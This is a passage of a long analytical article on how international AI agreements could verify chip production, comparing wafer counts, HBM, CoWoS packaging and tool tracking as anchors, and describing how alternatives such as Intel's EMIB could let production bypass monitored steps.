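# Should AI chip verification rest on wafers or on packaging?

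## How is an AI chip made, and what would verification need to establish?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running large neural networks. The most capable ones are packages in which one or more processor dies (rectangular circuits cut from a silicon wafer) sit beside stacks of fast memory, close enough for the whole assembly to work as one chip. Several proposals for international agreements on AI depend on controlling this hardware, because chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories. Verifying such an agreement would require knowing how many AI chips the world is making and whether anyone is making them in secret.

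A chip goes through many stages before it reaches a data centre, and inspectors could count at several of them. One proposal is to track the machines used in advanced packaging, the stage where manufacturers stack the memory and join it to the processor. But manufacturers can join them in more than one way. If they can switch from a monitored method to an unmonitored one, it may be better to count silicon wafers or the lithography machines that print circuits on them.

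### From wafer to accelerator

Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, pairs two processor dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. Nvidia designs the chip and relies on other companies for nearly everything else. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), TSMC and Samsung produce its wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung sell it memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products.

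The processor dies start on a logic wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the Blackwell wafers, and since October 2025 some of them have come from its plant near Phoenix, Arizona. At the wafer factory (the "fab"), the unit that can be counted is the wafer. Testing and cutting take another one to four weeks, and each wafer yields dozens of working dies, which can then be counted. The testing and cutting time and the die yield come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's estimates of the components that go into AI chips.

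Other companies make the memory at the same time. HBM consists of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, but its dies have vertical connections through the silicon so that they work in a stack. These connections take up room. TrendForce's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (2024) estimates that an HBM die is 35 to 45 percent larger than a DDR5 die (the standard kind for servers and PCs) of the same capacity. It also estimates that HBM takes more than two quarters to produce, from wafer start to final packaging, which is 1.5 to 2 months longer than DDR5. SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM in South Korea, and Micron makes it in Taiwan and Japan.

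The memory maker then stacks 8 or 12 DRAM dies on a base die that handles the logic, as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains. ServeTheHome reports that SK Hynix thins and cuts its wafers during this process and tests each completed stack before packaging, so that a bad stack does not waste space in an expensive package. An inspector at this stage could count DRAM wafers, memory dies or stacks, and the numbers differ a good deal. The B200 version of Blackwell has 192 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks of 24 gigabytes. If each die holds 24 gigabits (3 gigabytes), a stack has eight DRAM dies, so one accelerator uses 64 DRAM dies and eight base dies alongside its two processor dies. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, which by the same arithmetic means 96 DRAM dies.

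TSMC then joins processor and memory in a process called CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". Machines called bonders place the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with wiring dense enough to carry data between them, and join the parts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) states that conventional packaging cannot reach the density of connections that modern AI chips require. TSMC does this work on wafers too, with several packages on each, so an inspector could count interposer wafers going in and packages coming out. The inspector would also need to count scrapped packages, because the processor dies and memory in a failed package are lost with it.

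All of TSMC's CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan, so a Blackwell wafer made in Arizona travels roughly 7,000 miles before it is cut into dies. The finished package may then travel back to a Foxconn or Wistron plant in Texas that builds it into a server. This complicates verification because no single government can open every step to inspectors. But each border crossing also leaves records in two countries, so a state that wanted to falsify one set would have to worry about the other contradicting it.

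A count taken earlier in production gives more warning than a count of finished chips. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the accelerator ships, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. Those ten weeks exclude the wafer's time in the fab, and packaging, final assembly and testing take up about eight of them. Memory starts much earlier. If TrendForce's two-quarter figure covers production through to the finished stack, the DRAM wafer went into production about eight months before the accelerator shipped.

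It also means that figures from two steps will not match in any given quarter, even if they are reported honestly, because parts pile up between steps. In January 2026 Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of half-finished goods and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Some of this stock sits for a long time. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report of around 700,000 H200 chips (an older Nvidia model) in stock at the end of 2025, and estimates that new American export rules in April 2025 had stranded another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a model made for China. An inspectorate would have to count stocks as well as flows, because if it inferred production from sales it would have missed all of these chips for months.

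### Declared and undeclared production

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. They focus on cheating by a well-resourced state rather than by a smuggler. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chain is narrow and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

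There is a good practical reason to start at production. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if new chips are tracked successfully, existing ones need to be searched for only once, when the agreement begins. That search is hard. By their account, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Of the rest, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Every year without a production count adds to that remainder.

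Suppose a state declares how many wafers, dies, packages and finished chips each of its plants produces. Inspectors have to judge whether the declaration is complete for the listed plants and whether any plants are missing from it, and these questions call for different evidence. For a listed plant, inspectors can compare the declaration with the plant's records and with what they find on site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes this point about data centres, where an inspector can confirm that the right chips are present only with a record of which chips should be there. The comparison won't reveal a chip that nobody recorded. It can also fail for recorded chips, because staff can stage what inspectors see. As a warning of how that might happen, the paper cites the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired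 to smuggle chips to China.

Inspectors have no record to compare for an unlisted plant, so they would have to look for things it needs, such as specialised machines, skilled staff and a large supply of power. Koopmanschap and Barten think the problem is manageable for now, because a fab able to make frontier AI chips is too big and complex to build covertly. They expect this reason to weaken as smaller amounts of computing power become a concern for an agreement. Their argument is about fabs, so it does not necessarily apply to a packaging line.

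A harder case falls between these two, in which a listed plant makes chips it has not declared. A fab that openly makes phone processors could run some AI wafers among them. Inspectors would not detect this by looking for hidden buildings or misplaced machines.

### Tools, facilities and materials

Inspectors can monitor tools (lithography equipment, bonders and testers), facilities (fabs, memory plants and packaging plants), and materials in process (the wafers, dies, stacks and packages that move through those facilities). Proposals often fail to distinguish these, though *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) separates the tracing of chipmaking equipment and components from a registry of what chipmakers produce and sell.

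Inspectors can estimate a plant's capacity from its tools and facilities, but they need to track materials to estimate its output. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on the chips it can make. This costs little and is hard to dispute. But a plant has the same machines whether it runs at half or full capacity, so it could make many undeclared chips without exceeding the bound. Tool tracking is most useful for finding undeclared plants, because inspectors can investigate any machine that leaves its maker and never arrives at a declared site.

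For materials the basic technique is the material balance, which nuclear inspectors also use. Over any period,

material received = material shipped + material scrapped + increase in stock.

Suppose a packaging plant receives 100,000 Blackwell processor dies in a quarter. It ships 90,000 of them in 45,000 packages, can account for 4,000 as scrap, and adds 5,000 to its stock. That leaves 1,000 dies unaccounted for, enough for 500 accelerators. The gap might be due to theft, diversion or bad bookkeeping, but these figures don't show which, and they cover only this one plant.

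### Anchors and cross-checks

An agreement would probably monitor several steps, but it has to rely on one of them first. That step is the anchor, and inspectors compare everything else against the total counted there. A cross-check is a second measurement that tests a declaration made at another step.

In a small civilian example of cross-checking, Epoch AI estimated TSMC's 2025 output of 3-nanometre wafers by dividing the company's reported revenue by an assumed price per wafer, then compared the result with separate estimates from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's figures were 4 to 13 percent higher, depending on the quarter. Agreement this close makes a gross mistake in either estimate less likely, but a modest diversion would go undetected. In an adversarial setting, the second estimate must also come from a source the declaring state does not control, because a state that supplies both numbers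 can make them agree.

An anchor has to cover all production, or the total will be wrong, but a cross-check can be partial. Even if a packaging plant handled only half of a country's processor dies, inspectors there could still expose a false declaration if they found dies from a batch of wafers that the fab had never declared.

### Five tests for an anchor

Logic wafers, DRAM wafers, HBM stacks, packaging and lithography machines are all candidates. The same five questions apply to each.

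1. Does every route to a usable AI chip pass through it? "Usable" is the important word. Epoch AI describes logic dies, HBM and CoWoS as all necessary for chips like the B200, but a state in breach of an agreement might settle for a slower or less efficient chip and make up for it in numbers.
2. How much of its traffic is for AI? Packaging and HBM plants work mostly for AI customers, whereas most advanced logic wafers go into phones, PCs and other products. Where the traffic is mixed, inspectors need a way to tell an AI wafer from the rest, and cheats have something to hide behind.
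3. How accurately can inspectors count it? Percentages mislead here. As *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues, the danger lies in the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just in their share of the total. One percent of the 20.2 million chips above is about 200,000. Koopmanschap and Barten put the size at which satellites reliably spot a data centre at roughly 10,000 chips of the H100 class (the Nvidia generation before Blackwell), so a one percent error could fill some twenty sites at the edge of detection.
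4. How hard is it to hide? This covers both the secret plant and the secret shift at a declared one, and a step can do well on the first and badly on the second.
5. How intrusive is the inspection? Chipmakers guard their processes closely. Counting sealed boxes at a loading dock gives little away, while Wasil and colleagues also consider pulling sample chips partway through production and stationing inspectors permanently in the fab.

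The third and fifth tests conflict almost everywhere, since a closer count usually requires closer access. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting what inspectors see to what they need for the judgement they have to make. How much they need depends heavily on the second test. At a plant that makes only AI parts, counting parts at the door may be enough, but at a fab with hundreds of customers, inspectors must learn something about what is on each wafer, including wafers that have nothing to do with AI.

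## Why has packaging looked like a good place to monitor?

The best argument for monitoring packaging is that advanced packaging plants, unlike leading-edge logic fabs, work mostly for AI customers. Epoch AI has estimated this difference for 2025.

### How much of each component goes into AI chips

Epoch AI mostly used revenue to estimate how many accelerators four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) each made per quarter, and corrected for unsold stock. It then calculated how much of each component those chips needed and divided that amount by estimated world supply.

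| Component | Four designers, 2025 | Nvidia alone, 2025 | Nvidia alone, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM (by value) | about 90% | 69.3% | 45.6% |
| CoWoS packaging | about 87% | 58.5% | 53.4% |
| Logic wafers (3 to 5 nm processes) | about 10% | 7.4% | 5.4% |

The supply estimates for logic and memory are more solid than the one for packaging. TSMC reports its revenue from each generation of logic process, and memory makers disclose enough about HBM sales to put that market at about $35 billion in 2025. But TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI took analysts' figures for the end of each year and drew a straight line between them. Some of its results are close to outside estimates. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. Their estimates for Google's chips in 2025 were further apart, at 96,000 and 81,000, possibly because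 JP Morgan included other chips that Google's partner Broadcom works on. Analysts may also rely on the same supply-chain contacts, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, an error of ten or even twenty percentage points in the CoWoS share would not remove the contrast with logic.

This contrast makes counting errors more serious for logic wafers than for CoWoS wafers. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world made about 3.8 million logic wafers of this class in 2025, so the four designers used about 380,000. If inspectors couldn't tell AI wafers from the rest and lost track of 1 percent of the total, they would miss 38,000 wafers, equal to a tenth of what the four designers used. If they lost track of 1 percent of CoWoS wafers, they would miss about 6,400, equal to just over 1 percent of the CoWoS wafers the four used.

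The remaining 13 percent of CoWoS includes capacity used by designers that Epoch AI does not track, idle capacity and error, so some of it may also be for AI.

A leftover like this can help an inspector, as the HBM figures for late 2024 show. In the fourth quarter, Epoch AI could not attribute 36 percent of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four designers. The share fell to 15 percent in the next quarter. Chinese companies had reportedly been stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of December, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped them about 7 million stacks that month. So an outside group working from public data could see roughly where a large stockpile had come from. It would have had trouble doing so without the SemiAnalysis estimate, because the unattributed share had been around a third all year and only its dollar value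 jumped.

Epoch AI gives slightly different shares on other pages of its site. In an earlier analysis, it put the four designers above 90 percent for both HBM and CoWoS and at about 12 percent for logic. In May 2026, Epoch AI put them at 80 to 85 percent for CoWoS and about 11 percent for logic.

Most of the disagreement comes from timing. The earlier analysis assumed that a fab makes the logic die 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, while the later one assumed 10. The earlier analysis also compared 2025's chips with supply from a window that opened in autumn 2024. Supply was growing quickly, so an earlier window has a smaller total, and the same chips make up a larger share of it. Dividing the later estimate of roughly 560,000 CoWoS wafers by the earlier total of about 600,000 gives 93 percent instead of 87. The earlier analysis also assumed that half of the half-finished stock had already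 reached packaging, while the later one assumed 70 percent. The 80 to 85 percent figure is for the period after TSMC's new packaging lines opened in spring 2025. In the first quarter of that year, the four designers used 99 percent.

### What has changed in 2026

The gap between AI's share of packaging and its share of leading-edge logic is probably narrowing from both ends. Epoch AI expects AI's share of logic to grow as new chips such as Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. This seems to be under way. According to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced capacity in the third quarter, and Amazon's chip unit had obtained more of the 3-nanometre lines. In 2025 Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers together.

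Meanwhile, the packaging lines are taking on other work. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects demand for processors to run AI agents to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and cut Nvidia's share. The bank Mizuho also cited demand for server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run beside accelerators, when it raised its forecasts for TSMC. If many of those CPUs go through CoWoS, a packaging inspector will have to sort accelerators from other products, as a fab inspector would, though the job would still be much easier than at the fab. Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, so we can only guess how far the shares have moved since then.

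Packaging capacity is growing very fast. The analysts' figures that Epoch AI uses rise from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000 to 110,000 expected at the end of 2026. Mizuho raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027.

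This growth makes it hard for inspectors to establish a reliable baseline. The published figures for 2026 differ by up to 50,000 wafers a month, partly because analysts made them at different times while TSMC kept expanding. A state could hide a lot within that uncertainty, so inspectors would need to visit the lines repeatedly.

### What inspectors could see at a packaging plant

Packaging has two further advantages that don't depend on who the customers are.

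Very few packages fail, so a packaging plant would find it harder than a fab to divert good parts by reporting them as scrap. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) puts the yield of TSMC's CoWoS packaging above 98 percent, while Epoch AI gives a typical range of 50 to 85 percent for logic dies. If a fab with a true die yield of 70 percent reports 60 percent, it hides one in seven working dies, and its reported yield is still within the typical range. A packaging plant with a true yield of 98 percent would have to report 84 percent to hide the same fraction, and inspectors would want to know why the yield was so low. False scrap reports would be more plausible on a new line, where yields can start lower. The version of CoWoS that TSMC introduced for Blackwell, for example, had lower yields until a mask change fixed them in late 2024.

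AI chips also become easier to recognise at the packaging stage. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggest identifying current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices. The packaging plant adds the HBM, so an inspector there can see eight memory stacks around two very large dies. An inspector at the fab would have to recognise the circuits, which probably requires access to the customer's design.

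MIRI's drafters compare this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving a former missile plant. They think chips are harder to inspect, because the outside of a chip reveals little about what it can do. That worry is fair for wafers and sealed boxes of finished goods, but less so for a half-assembled package.

### Tracking the tools instead

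Epoch AI's 87 percent figure describes what passes through packaging plants and does not apply to the machines. Inspectors would need to track several types of machine, mainly to find undeclared plants.

*Thermocompression bonders* pick up a die, align it and press it down with heat until tiny solder bumps melt and join. Memory makers use them to build HBM stacks, and packaging plants use them to attach dies. Hanmi Semiconductor in South Korea and ASMPT in Singapore are important suppliers, and both also sell to makers of other multi-die products.

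*Hybrid bonders* join dies or wafers without solder. The plant polishes both surfaces until they are extremely flat, and the machine brings them together so that the copper pads on each side fuse directly. The Dutch company Besi makes machines that place single dies, and EV Group in Austria makes machines that join whole wafers. Camera sensors were an early mass use of hybrid bonding. Manufacturers also use it for flash memory and for processors with extra memory stacked on top.

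*Thinning and temporary-bonding tools* prepare wafers for stacking. A DRAM wafer for HBM must be so thin that it would break in handling, so the plant glues it to a stiff carrier, grinds it down from the back, and later releases it. Japan's DISCO is the leading maker of grinders, while EV Group and Germany's SÜSS MicroTec make temporary bonders. Plants that produce power electronics, sensors and ordinary phone memory also thin wafers, so a grinder on its own is very weak evidence of AI chips.

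*Interposer lines* produce wiring that is dense for packaging but coarse compared with a modern processor's. A plant can make it with older lithography machines and standard etching and plating equipment, which many older fabs have.

A packaging plant's output is nearly all for AI, but the machines inside it have many other buyers. A register of bonders would include many camera-sensor and memory plants, and inspectors would have to visit them or trust their declarations. A useful signal would be a site that has bought die bonders, thinning tools and temporary bonders and also receives HBM or large processor dies. To find such sites, the inspectorate would need shipment records from every toolmaker and some way to follow machines sold second-hand, because company accounts don't show where each machine is.

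Tool tracking does give early warning. Equipment makers were quoting TSMC lead times of at least seven to nine months in July 2026, so an inspectorate with access to their order books would learn of a new line well before it packaged anything. The warning would be less clear while legitimate capacity doubles every year or so, because a few extra machines are harder to notice among many orders. A state that stockpiled machines before the agreement began wouldn't appear in the order books.

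### What existing proposals monitor

Packaging appears in several proposals for international agreements, usually as one monitored step among many. The fullest list is in MIRI's draft, which would start monitoring at fabrication and cover HBM, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. Any facility that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The notes recommend starting with HBM production, logic fabrication and the steps after them, along with key inputs such as EUV machines.

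*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also covers packaging tools, because it defines AI chip manufacturing equipment to include anything used to package AI chips. Moving such equipment, even between member states, would require the agreement of both the United States and China, while equipment for other chips could move freely between members. The rule therefore depends heavily on how equipment is classified. The same hybrid bonder might need approval from two governments if the buyer planned to package accelerators, and none if the buyer said it was for camera sensors. The detailed equipment list would be in an annex, which would determine whether the rule had any effect on bonders and grinders.

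Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips through the supply chain. They would start at the fabs, because fewer than 20 fabs are necessary for making AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten give packaging more weight, pointing out that TSMC dominates advanced packaging for frontier accelerators, with "no current alternative at comparable scale or yield". Because there are also only three makers of HBM, ASML has a monopoly on EUV and TSMC has a near-monopoly on advanced logic, they conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from fabrication to its data centre. They think governments could, in the worst case, halt production altogether because so few plants are involved. Their argument depends on the whole supply chain being concentrated, but packaging doesn't have to be the most concentrated part, and they do not propose relying on it first.

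They also compared eight existing proposals. Six include some form of chip production tracking, and three include fab inspections. Packaging has no category of its own, which suggests that few people have worked out what packaging inspectors would do. Some proposals may still cover packaging (MIRI's is one of the eight), since the comparison groups similar measures together.

The most prominent recent proposal is Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published it in *AI 2040* in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the two countries would control new chips. They would order AI chip designers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and manufacturers, such as TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC, to supply only licensed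 customers. Auditors would work in the factories and in the data centres that receive the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that factories and buyers would have to register and accept inspections, and that buyers would need permission to resell. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Plan A's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, write that the deal would eventually include every country that controls part of the chip supply chain. That would bring in Taiwan's packaging plants and South Korea's memory makers.

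In these accounts, the rules cover chip factories in general and include nothing specific to packaging. But a rule about who may receive chips is hard to enforce at a fab, because fabs send their wafers to another plant. Auditors would have to be where the finished chips come out, after packaging. Astral Codex Ten calls control of new chips the easy part of the plan. Identifying the companies may be easy, but the plan already accepts that about 1.5 percent of existing chips will stay hidden, which leaves less room for leaks from new production.

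### Scarce does not mean indispensable

Packaging gained its reputation as a chokepoint partly because it was scarce. AI companies spent much of 2024 waiting for CoWoS capacity, so it was natural to conclude that whoever controlled CoWoS controlled AI chips. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

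A shortage at one production step shows that demand has outgrown capacity, not that the step is essential. The past two years make this fairly clear, since the worst shortage kept moving while the steps needed to make an accelerator stayed the same. It was in packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and in HBM by the second half of 2025. By May 2026, TSMC's chief executive was naming wafer supply as the bottleneck, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

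An inspectorate that chooses what to monitor by looking for the worst shortage can miss an essential input, and logic is the best example. Every accelerator needs a processor die, yet Epoch AI describes logic as a softer constraint than packaging or memory in 2024 and 2025, because AI designers who wanted more wafers could outbid phone makers for them.

Shortages also give customers a reason to look elsewhere. Wei was answering a question about EMIB, Intel's competing way of connecting dies. Outside packaging firms that work with TSMC were already expanding. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, TSMC was considering such an increase, which would make the alternatives even more attractive. The longer CoWoS stays scarce, the more packaging plants an inspectorate will eventually have to watch.

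Commercial scarcity is an even poorer guide to what a state trying to evade an agreement could do. Asia Times notes that American sanctions have seriously constrained China's wafer fabrication but have affected its large and sophisticated packaging industry much less. Koopmanschap and Barten are right that no alternative matches CoWoS for scale or yield. That is decisive for Nvidia, but a covert programme could use a worse process. A packaging line that ruined one package in five would be terrible for a business, but it would still produce four accelerators from every five sets of parts.

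## Which packaging routes can replace one another?

An agreement to monitor CoWoS would need to define it carefully, because TSMC uses the name for three constructions. CoWoS-S has one silicon interposer under all the dies. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with a redistribution layer, which is fine copper wiring in an organic insulator. CoWoS-L uses an organic interposer with small pieces of silicon set into it where neighbouring dies need the densest connections. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes CoWoS-L as the current mainstream version. TSMC has therefore already replaced the single silicon interposer in its main process for AI chips while keeping the name.

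An accelerator with HBM has two kinds of joint, one between the DRAM dies in a stack and one between the stack and the processor. A manufacturer can change either without changing the other. The table compares the main methods for each, assuming that an inspectorate began with the longest-established tools: silicon interposer lines for packaging and thermocompression bonders for memory.

| Route | Tracked tool it avoids | Specialised tools it still needs | Main cost | In volume in 2026? |
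|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Processor to HBM:* silicon interposer | None | Deep etching and copper filling, wafer thinning, accurate bonders | Limited size, much wasted silicon | Yes |
| Organic or redistribution-layer interposer | Deep etching and copper filling | Fine-line lithography and plating, accurate bonders | Coarser wiring, so less bandwidth along each die edge | Yes, though much of it is for CPUs |
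| Embedded silicon bridge | The interposer line | Tools to make bridges and build them into a substrate, accurate bonders | Warping in large packages, difficult power delivery | Yes for smaller packages; first batches of the largest |
| Glass or panel formats | Tools built for round wafers | Panel lithography and plating, drilling for glass | Breakage, warping, unproven yield | No |
| *Memory stack:* thermocompression bonding | None | Thermocompression bonders, wafer thinning | Slow, because the machine presses one die at a time | Yes |
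| Mass reflow with moulded underfill | Thermocompression bonders, in principle | Placement machines, ovens, moulding presses, wafer thinning | Thin dies warp in the oven | Yes |
| Hybrid bonding | Thermocompression bonders | Hybrid bonders, very fine polishing, exceptionally clean rooms | Dust and uneven surfaces ruin joints | For flash and camera sensors; in development for HBM |

### Replacing the interposer with a bridge

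To make a silicon interposer, a plant etches deep holes in a wafer, fills them with copper and prints wiring over them. It then grinds the wafer from the back until the copper shows, which leaves vertical connections called through-silicon vias. Once the dies are on the interposer, the plant mounts the assembly on a package substrate, a small organic circuit board. Inspectors could recognise an interposer production line by its etching, plating and thinning tools.

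Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) has no interposer. According to Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025), the manufacturer places small silicon bridges in cavities in the substrate, holds them there with adhesive, and builds insulating and metal layers over them. The processor and memory then sit directly on the substrate, with their edges over a bridge that carries data between them. Intel states that only the substrate differs and that the assembly steps are standard. This moves the difficult work from the packaging line to the substrate, which a specialist such as Japan's Ibiden can make elsewhere.

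Size is a strong reason to switch. A lithography machine can print about 850 square millimetres, or one reticle, in a single exposure. *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装* cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that a one-piece silicon interposer can reach about 3.3 reticles. CoWoS-L gets past this limit, but TSMC still makes the interposers on round wafers, and large squares fit badly into a circle. About ten square interposers of 5.5 reticles fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, covering two-thirds of it. At nine reticles, only five fit, covering a little over half. Small bridges can cover about 90 percent of the wafer, according to Intel's figure in Converge Digest's *Intel Advances Multi-Die Packaging Strategy*. 华尔街见闻 puts the saving in cost per package at 30 to 50 percent, but this is an estimate for a product that has barely entered production.

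The switch also changes what inspectors can count. Analysts measure CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers a month, but an EMIB plant uses none, so inspectors would have to count substrates or bridges instead. Intel uses 12 bridges in a package 80 millimetres across and 20 in one 120 millimetres across, according to *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (권, 2026). Ten thousand of the larger packages would need 200,000 bridges. But a bridge is only wiring on silicon, so an older fab could make bridges among many other products.

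A tool list can quickly go out of date, as EMIB's later history shows. When Intel announced EMIB in 2014, it advertised the absence of through-silicon vias as a saving. But power had to travel around the bridge to reach the parts of the die above it. TechPowerUp's *Intel Details EMIB-T Advanced Packaging for HBM4 and UCIe* reports that this caused voltage drops, which are a serious problem for fast memory. Intel's newer EMIB-T uses through-silicon vias to send power straight up through the bridge.

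An inspectorate that decided in 2014 to track the tools that make these vias would have missed the original EMIB completely. It would catch part of EMIB-T, at whichever plant makes the bridges, but miss the plant that assembles the accelerator. Tracking substrate tools as well would mean monitoring an industry that makes boards for nearly every kind of processor.

### How far customers have switched

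Google is the clearest case. SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that Google's next TPU (its in-house AI chip), codenamed Humufish, would use EMIB-T instead of CoWoS. Two weeks later, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) still treated this as an unconfirmed report. By late August, *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) described Google's adoption of EMIB as confirmed. The size of the order is less certain. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) gives the figure of more than 3 million for 2028, but a reported booking two years ahead may not lead to that many finished chips.

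Microsoft followed in November, when Intel (2026) announced that Microsoft would use EMIB for its own Azure chips. Microsoft's previous AI chips, Maia 100 and Maia 200, used CoWoS-S, according to 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026). The companies did not disclose which chip will use EMIB or in what volume. Two large customers that had relied on TSMC's packaging have now chosen a process with a different central component, although neither has yet received chips packaged with it in quantity.

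Intel is only now starting to produce the first large EMIB-T packages. At a briefing on 4 December 2026, its executives said that a package 120 millimetres square was in early production for a first customer and that they would expand output in 2027. They said they had also validated HBM from three memory makers, which 권 takes to be Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Intel gives the package's size as nine reticles, which is the combined area of the processor and memory dies, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). TSMC's reticle figures describe the interposer, so the two companies' numbers are not directly comparable.

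The yield of these packages is still unclear. A substrate this large can bend as it heats and cools, which pulls the tiny contacts out of line. Intel said its substrate yield was ahead of its year-end target but, as GeekRadar points out, did not disclose what share of the finished packages work. 华尔街见闻 reports a yield above 90 percent for EMIB-T assembly. SemiAnalysis is more cautious, because bridges that also carry power are harder to make in quantity. If Intel falls behind, Google's fallback is CoWoS.

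Intel has mass-produced the older form of EMIB since 2017, and has shipped more than 150 million units that use either EMIB-M (a version with added capacitors) or Foveros, its method for stacking dies. Most of these units are probably not AI accelerators, so the total is weak evidence about very large packages. But Intel's Xeon Max server processor, launched in 2023, used EMIB to connect HBM. EMIB is therefore proven for joining HBM to a processor, though EMIB-T is not yet proven at the size of a leading accelerator. A state that could accept smaller packages would not need to wait for the 2027 results.

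Demand for EMIB may also outlast the CoWoS shortage. TrendForce (2025) reports that Intel's vice president John Pitzer attributed the first surge to customers who could not get CoWoS. He said later customers came because EMIB could do things that CoWoS could not. Pitzer was promoting his own company's product, but Google's choice supports his account, since EMIB's size advantage remains however much capacity TSMC adds.

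### The same process in more plants

Packaging work can also move to another company without any change of process. ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and Amkor, which package chips for other firms, are building lines for CoWoS-L and CoWoS-R. 华尔街见闻 forecasts that the combined capacity of ASE and SPIL will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 50,000 at the end of 2027, and Amkor's from 20,000 to 30,000. The three would then have 80,000, against a UBS forecast of 250,000 for the whole industry. If these forecasts hold, inspectors who watched only TSMC's plants would miss nearly a third of the capacity for what is nominally TSMC's process.

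Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, links this spread to shortages of both CoWoS and advanced wafers. The largest known shift, however, involves CPUs. AMD is expected to rely on outside assemblers for its Venice server processors, which would use 270,000 of the assemblers' wafers in 2027, up from 50,000 in 2026. Neither Venice nor Nvidia's Vera, the main product 华尔街见闻 lists for CoWoS-R, has HBM. This work will give the assemblers equipment and experience, but it is weaker evidence that they can already build leading accelerators in volume. James calls EMIB the only credible second source after TSMC, which may be right for accelerators but is too strong for advanced packaging in general.

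Intel used to do all its EMIB assembly in its own plants, but it has now set up the process at Amkor's Songdo plant in South Korea. TrendForce reports that, under their agreement, Amkor will also offer EMIB in Portugal and at a plant under construction in Arizona. The Songdo plant already packages chips for other large American customers, so one building may soon house two competing processes. Inspectors would then have to know which line a set of dies went to before they could compare inputs with outputs.

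### Replacing the press with an oven

Memory makers have a similar choice when they stack DRAM dies. Samsung and Micron have mainly used thermocompression with a film. The plant covers each thinned die with insulating film, which softens under the bonder's heat and pressure and fills the gaps between the solder bumps. The bonder heats and presses each layer separately, so a 12-die stack occupies it for 12 full cycles.

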